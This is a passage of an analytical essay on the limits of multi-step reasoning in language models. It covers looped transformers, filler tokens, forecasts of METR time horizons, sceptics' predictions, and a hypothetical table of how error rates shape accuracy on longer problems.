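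OpenAI's researchers found that some architectural changes also help. According to a news report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once for each token. Like the repeated layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs, looping adds sequential operations without adding parameters. It would also let a model use its early layers again to recall a fact once it has worked out which fact it needs.

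Looping is a plausible explanation for the gains on multi-hop questions, but no public experiment compares Astra with a version of itself that runs its layers only once. The longest sequence of operations Astra can perform before writing a token is reportedly no more than twice that of GPT-4. Even a modest increase could matter a lot, because in the small transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained, a few extra layers doubled the number of moves a model could track. No one knows whether the same is true of large commercial models.

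Another result suggests that accuracy depends on more than the number of sequential steps. When the testers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question as filler, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 90%. Filler cannot carry intermediate results forward, but it gives the model more room to work on several parts of a problem at the same time. Some of Astra's ability to solve problems without written steps may therefore come from doing more work in parallel.

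Training on the test questions could explain some of the gains on published benchmarks, but not the gains on questions a researcher had just written. OpenAI's launch announcement attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the company has not published the model's size. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra therefore shows that the limit was not permanent, but not that scale removed it. Draganover urges all leading developers to publish the perplexity of their base models and their time horizons without written steps, as OpenAI has done. These figures would help separate the contribution of pretraining from that of other factors.

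### Forecasts and what happened

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how far METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks would rise by the end of the year. The best model measured by then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a horizon below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

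A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, it could solve 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from about 12 hours in February to about 80 by December.

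METR's earlier task set cannot show which forecast was closer, because METR considers the set's results unreliable above 16 hours. But a forecaster who had already allowed for faster progress found within two months that her estimate was too low.

Extrapolation from earlier models also underestimated progress in reasoning without written steps. The time horizon for this kind of reasoning had been doubling about once a year. At that rate, going from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to the testers' guess of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra would have taken two to four years, but both models came out in 2026. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true jump could be much smaller.

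Sceptics have made fewer predictions with dates and numbers, so their forecasts are harder to score. For example, LeCun claimed that only a major redesign could fix compounding errors, but the claim has no date, and it is unclear whether a change such as looped layers would count as a major redesign.

In their ZebraLogic paper in early 2025, Lin and colleagues predicted more specifically that training models to reason at length would raise scores on its logic puzzles more than making the models larger. Later scores support this prediction, but they also show that the paper's "curse of complexity" was not a lasting limit.

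Other sceptical positions concern the effects of AI more than its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society. No accuracy curve could confirm or refute that forecast, since it would hold even if models became perfect at long deductions.

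### A later bend or a flat curve

A sceptic can accept that newer models solve the benchmarks earlier models failed, and still reply that they may fail on longer problems. Most re-tests would miss such failures because they repeat the original experiment with problems of the original length. The table illustrates this with the percentage of problems that four hypothetical models solve.

| Model | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
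|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% slips per step, no recovery | 82 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% slips, no recovery | 98 | 82 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.02% slips, no recovery | 99.8 | 98 | 82 | 14 |
| 2% slips, 18% chance of recovery per step | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose researchers had published the finding that the model in the top row fails on 18% of ten-step problems. The model in the next row fails on 2% of them. Only about a ninth of the effect remains, so the finding would expire by Queen and Zou's threshold. Yet the newer model fails as often on 100-step problems as the older one did on ten-step problems. Each tenfold reduction in slips shifts the whole curve toward longer problems without changing its shape.

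Only the model in the bottom row is robust, yet a ten-step test would rank it below two models that are not. To tell whether a curve has moved or become flat, researchers have to lengthen the problems until the best models begin to fail, or show that they don't fail over a very wide range of lengths. Astra's perfect score on ten-hop lookup is consistent with either. Its results on the questions about the inventor's airport look like a curve that has moved out by a few steps.

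Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning would produce such a gap, because it works best on checkable tasks. Chains of ages, multiplication and Sudoku are all checkable, so their argument gives no reason to expect progress on such problems to stop. It does suggest that steady accuracy on longer versions of these problems would be a poor guide to performance on a year-long research project, where nobody can easily tell whether an early decision was right.

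When results are easy to score, researchers can easily repeat the experiment and developers can more easily train the failure away. Collections of re-tested findings therefore probably contain too many of these failures. Even in Queen and Zou's collection, the findings that persisted or strengthened mostly concern preferences and judgement.

Cotra argues that a flat curve may not be necessary. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a project that takes many people a year nearly always breaks into smaller pieces, and she suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, the depth of real work stops growing at some point, even as its total length keeps growing. AI agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of any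 size, with some agents managing others.

She doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Much also depends on what success rate counts as "consistently". If a project had ten such parts and a model had a 50% chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts, unless something caught the failures along the way. At 99% per part, it would complete all ten about nine times in ten.
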